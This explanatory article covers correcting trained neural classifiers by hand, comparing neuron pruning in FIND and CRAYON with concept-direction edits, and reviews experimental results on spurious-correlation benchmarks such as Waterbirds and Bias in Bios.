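# Correcting a Trained Neural Network by Hand: Pruning Neurons Versus Editing Concepts

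## Why people edit parts of a trained network, and what they can select

Editing a trained neural network by hand means inspecting what its internal parts respond to, then removing or altering the parts that should not affect its answer. The editor may be an expert or a crowd worker with no training in machine learning. The network is usually a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, and people usually edit it because it reaches right answers from the wrong evidence. For example, it may use the background of a photograph to identify a bird, or a person's gender to work out their occupation from a biography. Background and gender are spurious concepts in these tasks because they predict the label in the training data but are not valid reasons for it.

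Some editing methods let a person select individual neurons, the units of a network layer. Others let a person select concepts, which are properties with a human meaning, such as "grass" or "beak". A network may represent a concept across many neurons.

### How a classifier comes to rely on the background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the standard test case, a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of existing photographs and labelled each one a waterbird (gulls, pelicans, mallards and the like) or a landbird. Then they pasted it onto a picture of ocean or lake, or onto a picture of forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each class got the matching background. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, list the resulting counts:

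| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water would be right on 1,057 + 3,498 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) and wrong on the other 240. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of class and spurious concept it handles worst, would be zero.

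Real training comes close to this at first, because standard training minimises the average error and 240 exceptions have little effect on that average. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a common image network, for one pass through the data, it reached 93.8% average accuracy on test images but 6.7% in the worst group. After 300 passes, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. By then the network classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, so it seems to have memorised many of them without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

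Average accuracy barely reflects this. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set. If they are the worst group, raising their accuracy from 60% to 100% would add less than half a percentage point to the average.

Half the birds of each class in the benchmark's test set appear on each background, but Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their training proportions when they report average accuracy. The imaginary background-only classifier would score 95% with this weighting and 50% without it, so average accuracies from different papers may not be comparable. The benchmark also mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), so some of the error in published worst-group figures probably comes from the labels.

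Sagawa and colleagues addressed the problem without editing, by training networks to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. With strong limits on memorisation, this raised worst-group accuracy to about 85%. But the method needs a background label for every training image, so somebody must already have suspected that the network would rely on the background. Lee and colleagues argue that in practice irrelevant image content is too varied to categorise easily. Hand editing is meant for cases where nobody has labelled the spurious concept, and a person finds it by inspecting the network.

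The text counterpart of Waterbirds is *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a set of 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. The task is to predict a person's occupation from their biography with the opening sentence removed. The spurious concept is gender, which the researchers inferred from pronouns.

### Correcting a prediction and correcting the model

In much of the earlier work on human correction, the system explained one prediction at a time and the person said what was wrong with the explanation. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a mail program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball and displayed the words behind each decision. Users could add words, delete them or change their importance. In a study with 77 participants, those who had these controls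 produced better classifiers in half an hour than those who could only label messages (0.85 against 0.77 on the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1). When the researchers recomputed the results offline with every word as a feature, the group without the controls scored higher (0.94 against 0.87). That group had labelled almost four times as many messages.

The classifier in that program was naive Bayes, which combines a separate probability for each word. Changing a word's importance therefore changed how the program treated all messages containing it, even though the user had been looking at only one of them. The parts of this simple model are the words themselves. A deep network has layers of unnamed quantities between the words and the answer, so a user who objects to a word has no obvious quantity to change.

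One way around this is to change the training data. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction of any classifier. It deletes pieces of the input at random, records how the output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. The pieces with the largest weights are the explanation. The researchers applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. The classifier scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on websites about the same two subjects, because it had learned names and message headers. In each round, crowd workers looked at ten explanations and marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. Three rounds took each chain of workers about 11 minutes and removed about 200 words. Accuracy on the websites rose, even though the workers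 had never seen them.

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, named the problem that all of this work addresses. A prediction can be "right for the wrong reasons", in which case the model learns nothing from the correct label. In their method, CAIPI, the user marks which pieces of the explanation are irrelevant. CAIPI then adds copies of the example to the training data, with those pieces randomised and the label unchanged. They tested it on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner whose shade gave away the label during training but was random at test time. Accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one corrected copy of every training image. However, the user was simulated and never missed a patch. A person would have had to correct tens of thousands of images, or notice the pattern and write a rule.

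People do less well than simulated users. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019), 25 machine learning practitioners added and removed words in a sentiment classifier, with feedback on accuracy after each change. On average, the models did not improve. Larger simulations with other datasets and learning algorithms gave the same result. Wu, Weld and Heer attribute this to users fixing the error they see and overlooking the rest. They suggest showing people an overview of the whole model before asking for changes, but did not test this. Their study covers only word selection in sentiment analysis, so it gives a reason to try feedback on a model's parts but does not show that such feedback works.

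*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) cites this result to argue for feedback on the components of a text classifier. If a person switches off an internal component, the change applies to every input, including kinds of input the person never saw. The risk is that a mistaken deletion also applies to every input.

Bias in Bios gives another reason to work inside the network. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and retrained the classifiers. In male-dominated occupations, the classifiers still identified women's occupations less reliably than men's. For the neural network, the correlation between this gap and the share of women in an occupation fell only from 0.82 to 0.74, because other words also carried information about gender. Deleting the obvious inputs therefore doesn't remove the concept, and someone who wants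 to remove it has to find where the network forms it.

### A neuron is a coordinate, a concept is a direction

In a layer with three neurons, a photograph of a waterbird on a lake produces three numbers, one activation per neuron, which form a vector such as *h* = (4, 2, 1). Each neuron is one coordinate of this vector. (In an image network, "neuron" usually means a whole channel, which is one filter that produces a grid of activations across the picture.) A concept is a direction in the same vector space, or a subspace if it needs several directions.

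Suppose later layers measure "water background" along *w* = (1, 1, 0), which adds the first two activations, and "long beak" along *b* = (1, −1, 0), which subtracts the second from the first. The photograph then scores 6 for water and 2 for beak.

An editor who wants to remove water might notice that neuron 1 is strongly active on lakes and prune it, that is, set it permanently to zero. Or the editor might project out the water direction, which means subtracting from *h* exactly as much of *w* as it contains:

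*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w* = (4, 2, 1) − (6/2)(1, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 1)

| | Activations | Water score | Beak score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | (4, 2, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 set to zero | (0, 2, 1) | 2 | −2 |
| Water direction projected out | (1, −1, 1) | 0 | 2 |

Pruning the neuron leaves a third of the water score, which neuron 2 carries, and turns the evidence for a long beak into evidence against it. Projection removes the water score completely and leaves the beak score unchanged.

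Projection preserves the beak score in this example because *w* and *b* are perpendicular. If the network read the beak from neuron 1 alone, projection would cut that score from 4 to 1. If water lay along (1, 0, 0), projection and pruning neuron 1 would be identical. Projection can also produce vectors that never occurred in training. Many layers never output negative values, for example, but here the second activation has become −1. Most importantly, someone has to find *w*, and projecting out a slightly wrong direction leaves some of the water signal in place. Pruning avoids this search because the neurons are already given, though someone still has to interpret them.

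A neuron may be hard to interpret because it can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Neuron 1 in the example, which feeds both the water score and the beak score, is one. Anthropic (2023) gives the best-known case, a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Pruning that neuron to remove one response would also remove the other. Researchers now dispute how common such neurons are. Cammarata says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in current models are understandable, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron in a language model seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

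There are several ways to obtain the concepts. Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start from examples. To find "striped", they collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, run both through the network, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the concept activation vector is the vector perpendicular to it. Its quality depends on the photographs. If most of the striped things are zebras on grass, the vector will partly represent grass.

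A concept bottleneck model is trained to score a fixed list of concepts, such as wing shape or eye colour, and then to predict the label from those scores alone (Koh and colleagues, 2020, *Concept Bottleneck Models*). A user who sees a wrong score can overwrite it and get a new prediction for that input. To change the model's behaviour on all inputs, the user has to alter the weight that the final layer gives to the concept, as Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) proposed in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a weakness called leakage, in which the scores carry extra information that the final layer learns to use. For example, if the "beak" score is 0.62 for birds on lakes and 0.58 for birds in forests, both look like ordinary beak scores, but the final layer can use the difference to infer the background.

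A sparse autoencoder finds features without a list of concepts made in advance. It is a second network, trained to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions, called features. It learns many features but can use only a few for any one input. Researchers hope that when a neuron responds to both cats and cars, the autoencoder will learn a separate feature for each. The features have no names, so a person has to look at the inputs that activate each one and decide what it stands for, as with neurons.

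### Four steps

Most of the methods start by showing the person the network's parts. They usually represent each part by the inputs that activate it most, as clouds of phrases for a text network or cropped patches for an image network, but some simply list concept names with their weights. Such displays can change what people notice about a network and whether they trust it. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students the predictions of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Twelve students mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing which pixels the classifier used, and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

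Next, the person chooses, either by answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patch is on the bird, or by deciding which class a part should support. Several people may vote on the yes-or-no questions. Some later methods use a language model for this step instead.

The next step is to edit the selected part. Pruning permanently sets a neuron, or the weight on a concept, to zero. Ablation replaces an activation with zero or with its average value, so later layers cannot use the original value. Other methods keep the concept and change how strongly the network responds to it.

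The last steps are fine-tuning, which is further training of some or all of the weights, and testing. Fine-tuning lets the network make up for what it lost, though some methods, including that of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, don't require it. It can also restore the reliance that the edit was meant to remove, because the training data are usually the same as before. On Waterbirds, the background still matches the bird 95% of the time, so training still rewards any use of it. In the three-neuron example, after the editor has pruned neuron 1, fine-tuning only has to triple the weight on neuron 2 to bring the photograph's water score back to 6.

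Revealing this requires test images in which background and bird vary independently, because a test on data similar to the training set would miss it. Sagawa and colleagues could make such images only because they had pasted the pictures together themselves. For their two other datasets, celebrity faces and sentence pairs, they could not make more examples of the rare groups.

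## Disabling the hidden features of a text classifier: FIND

FIND, short for Feature Investigation and Disabling, applies these steps to text classifiers. Its "features" are the neurons in the layer just before the output. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues draw a word cloud for each neuron and ask crowd workers which class the words suggest. If the majority's answer differs from the class the neuron supports in the network, they disable the neuron, which is a form of pruning.

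### From a neuron to a word cloud

The researchers worked mainly with a small convolutional network. It turns each word of a text into a fixed list of 300 numbers and passes 30 filters over the text. Ten of the filters cover two words at a time, ten cover three and ten cover four. Each filter computes a score at every position, and the network keeps only the highest. Any text therefore becomes 30 numbers, *f* = (*f*₁, …, *f*₃₀), one per filter. The final layer turns these into class probabilities:

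*p* = softmax(*Wf* + *b*)

*W* is a table of weights with one row per class and one column per neuron, *b* is a constant for each class, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, the final layer has only 62 parameters, compared with about 27,000 in the filters. Anyone who knew what each neuron detected could interpret the layer directly, because column *i* of *W* shows which class neuron *i* supports.

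To find out what a neuron detects, the researchers use layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique starts with a neuron's activation and distributes it backwards through the network, giving each input a share in proportion to its contribution. If neuron *k* has *n* inputs *x*ⱼ with weights *w*ⱼₖ and a constant *b*ₖ, the contribution of input *j* is

*z*ⱼₖ = *x*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ + *b*ₖ/*n*

and the relevance it receives from neuron *k* is

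*R*ⱼ←ₖ = *z*ⱼₖ / (ε + sum of all *n* contributions) × *R*ₖ

where *R*ₖ is the relevance of neuron *k* and ε is a tiny number that keeps the division stable. Suppose three inputs contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a neuron whose relevance is 8. The contributions add up to 4, so the inputs receive 6, 4 and −2, which again add up to 8. The same calculation then runs on the layer below, until it reaches the words. Most users of the technique start from the output, to explain a prediction. FIND starts from a hidden neuron, to explain what activates it.

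Each filter in this network keeps only its highest-scoring position, so all the relevance goes to the two, three or four words there. The researchers collect these phrases from every training text and draw them as a word cloud, in which a larger font means a higher activation. One neuron's cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". That neuron should support the positive class in a sentiment classifier, but it shouldn't support any class in a classifier that sorts products into categories.

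### The vote and the mask

Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, judged each word cloud. In the two experiments that tried to correct a network, they could choose one of the two classes or answer that the cloud could fit either. The researchers then compared the majority's choice with the neuron's weights. With two classes, only the difference between a neuron's two weights affects the probabilities. For example, one neuron in a restaurant-review classifier had weights of 0.209 for "positive" and 0.385 for "negative", so it counted as evidence of a negative review, although some workers thought its cloud was positive.

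To disable neurons, the researchers add a mask *Q*, a table of the same shape as *W* that starts out full of ones:

*p* = softmax((*W* ∘ *Q*)*f* + *b*)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying each weight by the matching entry of *Q*. Setting column *i* of *Q* to zero cuts neuron *i* off from every class, however active it is. The last step fine-tunes the final layer on the original training data while the filters and the mask stay frozen.

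Fine-tuning cannot bring a disabled neuron back, because the frozen mask still multiplies its weights by zero, however they change. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, classify this as a hard constraint, the only one among the methods they compare. Most of the others change the training data or add a penalty to the training loss, and training can leave some of that penalty in place if this improves predictions. Freezing the filters also prevents the other neurons from learning to detect what the disabled ones detected. But if some of them already carry the same information, the final layer can still give them more weight.

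### Whether people can judge a neuron

The first experiment tested the word clouds. The researchers used very little training data, so that some neurons would detect useful patterns and others would not. They trained one set of networks on 500 Yelp restaurant reviews and another on 100 Amazon reviews from four product categories. For the Yelp networks, workers rated each cloud on a five-point scale from mostly positive to mostly negative. Each answer scored between −2 and 2, depending on how well it matched the neuron's weights. The ten neurons with the best average scores formed rank A, the next ten rank B and the last ten rank C.

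The researchers then disabled one or two ranks at a time. They repeated the experiment with a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text word by word in both directions. The table gives macro F1, an F1 score that counts every class equally, averaged over three networks.

| Ranks disabled | Yelp, convolutional | Amazon, convolutional | Yelp, BiLSTM | Amazon, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
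| A | 0.676 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| B | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| C | 0.743 | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.817 |
| A and B | 0.599 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.734 |
| A and C | 0.678 | 0.669 | 0.787 | 0.754 |
| B and C | 0.705 | 0.754 | 0.769 | 0.752 |

In the convolutional networks, removing the rank A neurons hurt performance most and removing the rank C neurons hurt it least. The workers' ratings therefore matched how useful the neurons were, at least when the neurons were grouped in tens. There is less evidence that removing the worst neurons improves a network. On Yelp it raised the score by 0.011, but scores varied by about 0.04 between runs, and on the Amazon reviews it lowered the score slightly.

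The BiLSTM results are weaker. On Yelp, removing the neurons that people rated highest (rank A) made almost no difference, while removing rank B did more harm. On the Amazon reviews the order was as expected, but ranks A and B differed by only 0.005. A BiLSTM neuron's value can be positive or negative, so each neuron needed two word clouds, one for the words that raised its value most and one for those that lowered it most. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that these clouds, made from the top three words of each text, did not represent the neurons accurately.

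They also point out that the BiLSTM's neurons are highly redundant. On Yelp, disabling 20 of the 30 neurons never lowered the score by more than 0.036. This redundancy would be a problem for hand editing even if the word clouds were perfect, because when many neurons store the same information, a person has to find nearly all of them to remove it.

### Gender in biographies and in abusive language

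The second experiment used biographies of surgeons and nurses from Bias in Bios. A classifier trained on them often mistakes female surgeons for nurses and male nurses for surgeons. To measure this, the researchers compared error rates between biographies that contain male terms, such as "he" or "husband", and those that contain female terms. "Nurse" is the positive class, so a false positive is a surgeon whom the classifier labels a nurse. The false positive equality difference (FPED) is

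FPED = |FPR − FPR(male)| + |FPR − FPR(female)|

where FPR is the false positive rate for all biographies and the other two are the rates for each group. If the classifier mislabelled 6% of all surgeons, 2% of those with male terms and 20% of those with female terms, FPED would be 0.04 + 0.14 = 0.18. The false negative equality difference (FNED) does the same for nurses labelled as surgeons. Both are zero if the error rates don't depend on gender.

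The researchers also trained networks to detect abusive language, using a dataset by Waseem and Hovy in which "abusive" covers racist and sexist texts. Classifiers trained on it tend to label harmless texts about women as abusive. The numbers of disabled neurons below are averages over three networks.

| | Neurons disabled, of 30 | FPED | FNED | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
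| Biographies: crowd's choices | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies: stricter rule | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive language: original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive language: crowd's choices | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abusive language: stricter rule | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

On the biographies, the crowd workers' choices cut FPED by about a third and FNED by more than half, while macro F1 fell by only 0.016. But they kept some neurons that mixed gender with occupation and responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". The researchers had told the workers not to treat gender terms as evidence for either class, but with only three possible answers, they could not report that a word cloud was about both nursing and women. Most chose the occupation, which matched the weights, so the neuron stayed.

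The researchers then asked one annotator to disable every neuron whose prominent phrases included gender terms, even if they also included occupational ones. This stricter rule reduced both measures further. It is unclear exactly how many neurons the annotator disabled, because the researchers report 12 out of 30, which is 40%, but call it 33%. The full results in their appendix do not include neuron counts that would resolve the discrepancy.

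On either figure, the annotator disabled about as many neurons as the crowd and lost about as much accuracy, but removed considerably more bias, so the choice of neurons mattered. This evidence is useful because the experiment had no control in which the researchers disabled random neurons or fine-tuned the final layer without disabling any.

Some bias remained even under the stricter rule, perhaps because the annotator looked only for explicit gender terms and missed the other words that De-Arteaga and colleagues had found informative.

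The crowd's choices made the bias worse on abusive language. FPED rose from 0.232 to 0.303, while FNED stayed about the same. Bias also increased when the researchers tested the edited networks on Wikitoxic, a separate set of comments. As with the biographies, the workers had kept neurons that responded to both gender and the class, for example to "these girls are terrible". Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did not expect the increase or test its cause. One plausible cause is the fine-tuning. With 12 other neurons disabled, it may have increased the final layer's weights on the mixed neurons, making the word "girls" in a harmless text stronger evidence of abuse.

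The stricter rule helped only a little here, and it reduced performance more. It removed 18 of the 30 neurons, and the F1 score for abusive texts fell from 0.682 to 0.614. FPED ended 0.027 below its original value, which is no more than the variation between runs. On Wikitoxic, FPED stayed close to its original value. The original networks had an F1 score of only 0.179 for abusive comments on that dataset, so they were already hardly usable.

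The two tasks probably differ in how easily a person can separate gender from the class. A biography can show that someone is a nurse without mentioning gender, but a sexist insult usually mentions women. A neuron that detects such insults is useful and biased for the same reason, so disabling it removes useful evidence along with the bias.

### Networks tested on unfamiliar data

The third experiment tested whether disabling neurons helps a network on data unlike its training data. The researchers reused the task on which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had tested LIME. They trained networks on Christian and atheist posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection, then tested them on other posts and on the websites from the LIME test. Based on the crowd's answers, they disabled an average of 14.33 of the 30 neurons. This lowered macro F1 from 0.853 to 0.828 on the posts but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799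 on the websites, mostly because the networks recognised atheist sites better.

Like the classifier in the LIME study, the networks had learned to treat people's names, including Keith, Gregg and Schneider, as signs of atheism. Names help classify other newsgroup posts but not the websites, so a small loss on the posts is expected from a successful correction. A user who had only newsgroup posts to test on would have seen the score drop and might well have reversed the edit.

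The gains were much smaller when the problem was less obvious. The researchers trained sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, then disabled six neurons based on the crowd's answers. One of these neurons responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive clothing reviews but aren't the reason for the rating. Macro F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews and from 0.793 to 0.797 on a mixture of products. Both gains were statistically significant, but there was little to correct because most of the neurons were already relevant.

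### Larger networks and later work

The human work FIND requires grows with the number of neurons. If ten workers judge each neuron's word cloud, a network with 30 neurons needs 300 answers, while BERT-base, a widely used language model at the time, would need 7,680 for the 768 neurons before its final layer. For such models, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest instead disabling attention heads, which combine information from different words. They also note that word clouds can reveal sensitive text from the training data.

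Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni have no complete answer for polysemantic neurons, but propose combining FIND with methods that train a network to keep different kinds of information apart. Their released code supports only convolutional networks and lists BiLSTMs and transformers as future plans. Lertvittayakumjorn's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration*, describes FIND as a framework for "simple deep text classifiers".

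In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) reviewed 15 studies in which people corrected language-processing models. Only FIND asked for feedback on neurons. They conclude that FIND works better on obvious problems than on subtle ones, because an overview of a whole network can hide rare errors. The results on newsgroups and clothing reviews support this. However, their example of an obvious problem is gender bias in abusive language detection, where the crowd's choices had increased the bias, so the biographies would have been a better example.

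Their survey also repeats the criticism that researchers across the field often test on problems that simple text processing could solve. This applies to the newsgroup experiment, where a program that deletes names might have achieved much of the same improvement. FIND's advantage is that nobody has to suspect the names beforehand, but the researchers did not compare it with a simpler method.

Few of the later projects extend FIND directly. Two of its three developers, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, later worked with Zylberajch on *HILDIF* (2021), which uses training examples instead of neurons. People correct a BERT model by judging the examples that most influenced its predictions. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) describes FIND as the most closely related work, but its method also lets users investigate individual texts, which FIND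 does not.

*NeuroInspect* (2023) warns that removing a neuron can damage a network because every class uses the same neurons, and proposes reducing the neuron's influence instead. FIND's mask has this drawback because it sets a neuron's weights to zero for all classes at once. Lee and colleagues nevertheless prune neurons in image networks and, like FIND, base the pruning on crowd workers' answers.

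The parts that people inspect have changed too. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which also uses biographies, a person judges sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons and ablates the irrelevant ones. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for examining such features in a text classifier. Like FIND's word clouds, it shows text that activates a feature. Users can also enter their own text to see whether it activates the feature, and check which classes the model confuses when the feature is active.

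*UNMASK* (2026) uses no human annotators. A language model proposes patterns in the text that might act as shortcuts, and a statistical test keeps those associated with a label. The method then removes each pattern from the text to see whether the classifier's prediction changes. This check matters because two models can learn different shortcuts from similar data. BERT relied on some patterns that had no effect on RoBERTa, a related model, and the correlations in the dataset alone would not have shown this difference.

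## Pruning an image classifier's neurons by yes-or-no votes: CRAYON

CRAYON, short for Correcting Reasoning with Annotations of Yes Or No, applies a similar idea to photographs. Lee and colleagues showed crowd workers small pieces of images instead of FIND's word clouds and asked whether each piece was relevant to the task. CRAYON-Pruning uses the answers to remove neurons. A second method, CRAYON-Attention, keeps every neuron and retrains the network to rely on different parts of the picture. The researchers applied both methods to the same trained networks, so the study also compares neuron pruning with a method that doesn't select neurons.

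### From three patches to a pruned neuron

The networks are ResNet50s, which have 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer. For each neuron, the researchers found the three images that activated it most and drew a red rectangle around the patch of each image where the activation was strongest. A worker then answered one yes-or-no question about each patch. For Waterbirds, the question was whether the patch was on the bird's body. If at least two of a neuron's three patches got a "no", the researchers pruned the neuron. Finally, they fine-tuned the last layer with the ordinary classification loss.

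Only one worker judged each patch, so a neuron's majority vote counted one answer for each of its three patches. Many neurons also shared patches. On Waterbirds, the 2,048 neurons had only 2,060 different patches instead of 6,144, so each answer counted towards three neurons on average. FIND collected ten opinions on each neuron, which made it less sensitive to one careless worker.

The whole study used 5,893 participants and three datasets. Biased CelebA contains 20,200 training photographs of faces, and the task is to detect a smile. The spurious concept is hair colour. In 10,000 photographs the person has black hair and smiles, in 10,000 the person has blond hair and doesn't, and each of the other two combinations appears in only 100. The Backgrounds Challenge has nine classes, such as dogs, fish and wheeled vehicles. Its main test swaps the pictures' backgrounds at random and measures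 how often the network still recognises the object.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and Biased CelebA, and accuracy with shuffled backgrounds for the Backgrounds Challenge. Results after further training are averages over five random seeds.

| | Waterbirds | Biased CelebA | Backgrounds Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons pruned, of 2,048 | 1,034 | 1,871 | 407 |
| Original network | 28.35% | 32.60% | 78.27% |
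| More ordinary training | 22.49% | 37.82% | 77.86% |
| CRAYON-Pruning | 68.97% | 69.51% | 78.61% |
| CRAYON-Attention | 72.31% | 83.29% | 80.85% |
| Both | 76.04% | 84.38% | 81.66% |

Pruning more than doubled worst-group accuracy on the two datasets with two classes. Mean accuracy over the four groups also rose, from 72.08% to 83.13% on Waterbirds and from 73.71% to 86.75% on Biased CelebA, so any losses in the other groups were smaller in total than the worst group's gain.

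On Biased CelebA, the researchers removed 91% of the neurons, perhaps partly because of how they worded the question. They asked workers whether a patch implied the presence of a smile, so workers could reasonably have answered "no" to a patch showing a closed, unsmiling mouth. The rule would then prune a neuron that detects such mouths, even though it is useful for this task. For CRAYON-Attention, they asked whether one could tell if the person was smiling, which avoids this problem. The difference in wording might explain some of pruning's 14-point deficit on this dataset, though the researchers did not test this.

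### The alternative: votes on attention maps

CRAYON-Attention starts from saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image that most affected the network's prediction. Two workers judged whether the map of each training image was relevant. The researchers counted a map as relevant if both workers said "yes" and as irrelevant if both said "no". They did not use maps with split answers to guide attention.

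They then fine-tuned the whole network with a loss that adds two penalties to the usual one for wrong labels. If the workers had approved an image's map, the loss penalizes attention to places that the original map left dark, and if they had rejected it, the loss penalizes attention to places that the map highlighted. The penalty based on approved maps matters more. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 46.57% without it, compared with 67.38% without the penalty based on rejected maps. This makes sense because a rejected map rules out one region without showing where the bird is.

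When the researchers combined the methods, they pruned first, because attention training can change what a neuron responds to, making the workers' answers about its patches outdated. On Biased CelebA, the combination was 1.1 points better than attention alone, less than the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, it was 3.7 points better, but its results varied by about 3.4 points. Pruning may therefore add little to attention guidance.

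### What could explain the improvement

Any method that trains a network further might improve it just through the extra training. To check this, Lee and colleagues continued ordinary training without any votes. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 22.49%, with a variation of 12 points between runs, so extra training alone does not explain CRAYON's gains.

This control doesn't rule out that removing any 1,034 neurons would have helped, or that refitting only the last layer would have. Lee and colleagues report no test with randomly chosen neurons. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) includes such a test for a related problem, a network that had learned to read text printed on its training images. Removing neurons whose automatically written descriptions mentioned text raised the network's accuracy on test images with misleading text by 4.9 points, from 58.8%.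 Removing arbitrary neurons also helped, but much less.

*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) provides evidence on the last layer. Its method chooses neurons without human help. For each class, it compares a neuron's typical activation on misclassified images with its typical activation on correctly classified ones. A neuron that responds to forest, for instance, tends to be more active on the waterbirds that the network mistakes for landbirds. NeuronTune sets such neurons to zero and retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each class.

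On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% after ordinary training, 82.7% after the balanced retraining alone and 92.2% with the neurons zeroed as well. About half of the gain therefore came from retraining alone. On a CelebA hair-colour task, the corresponding figures were 47.2%, 53.9% and 83.1%, so zeroing neurons accounted for most of the gain. The choice of neurons can clearly matter, but CRAYON's results don't show how much of its own gain came from that choice.

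NeuronTune needed held-out images to find the neurons. With training images, its result on Waterbirds fell to 78.0%, probably because the network had memorised many of them. People judging patches don't have this difficulty, since they can see that a patch of forest isn't a bird even if the network classified the image correctly.

### The low starting point

Ordinary training produced a much better network in two other studies than in CRAYON's, although all three used ResNet50. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before any correction was 72.6% in NeuronTune (Zheng and colleagues) and 62.6% in *SLIM* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2024), compared with 28.35% in CRAYON. CRAYON-Pruning raised accuracy to 68.97%, which is a large improvement on a weak network but still lower than NeuronTune's uncorrected result.

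The same problem affects Lee and colleagues' report that CRAYON outperforms 12 other methods. One of these, Just Train Twice, gives more weight to training images that a first network misclassified. It reached 46.88% in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but 83.1% in those of Xuan and colleagues and 86.7% in the results that Zheng and colleagues list. The last figure comes from a network selected using background labels for validation images, which explains some of the difference. Even so, CRAYON's lead may not hold for networks trained in other ways.

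All five runs on a dataset started from the same original network, so they do not show how much the results depend on that network. In *CRAYON*, an earlier version of the study, Lee, Payani and Chau trained five separate networks for Waterbirds and generated the votes by computer from outlines of the birds. Average worst-group accuracy rose from 25.31% to only 49.75% with pruning, 47.91% with attention and 60.82% with both. Either the starting networks or the simulated votes could explain the lower figures.

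The pruning results varied less on Biased CelebA. The earlier version, which kept a neuron only if workers approved all three patches, reached 68.82%, almost the same as under the later majority rule. Computer-generated votes gave 69.30%.

### Why pruning did little with nine classes

On the Backgrounds Challenge, pruning raised accuracy on pictures with shuffled backgrounds by only 0.34 points. A model that relies on backgrounds is less accurate when a picture's new background comes from any class than when it comes from the picture's own class. Pruning reduced this gap from 12.99 points to 12.18, while attention guidance reduced it to 8.52.

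Lee and colleagues' explanation is that a concept irrelevant to one class can be relevant to another. Workers judged each patch against the label of the image it came from. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs, but its three strongest images belong to the vehicle class and show a dog at a car window. The workers answer "no" because the highlighted area isn't the vehicle, and the neuron is pruned, even though the network uses it to recognise dogs. This conflict doesn't arise in Waterbirds, because the background is irrelevant to both classes. CRAYON-Attention also avoids it, because each vote concerns one image and its class.

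The researchers didn't test this explanation. The network may simply have changed very little, because here they pruned only a fifth of the neurons and fine-tuned the last layer with a learning rate 50 times lower than on Waterbirds.

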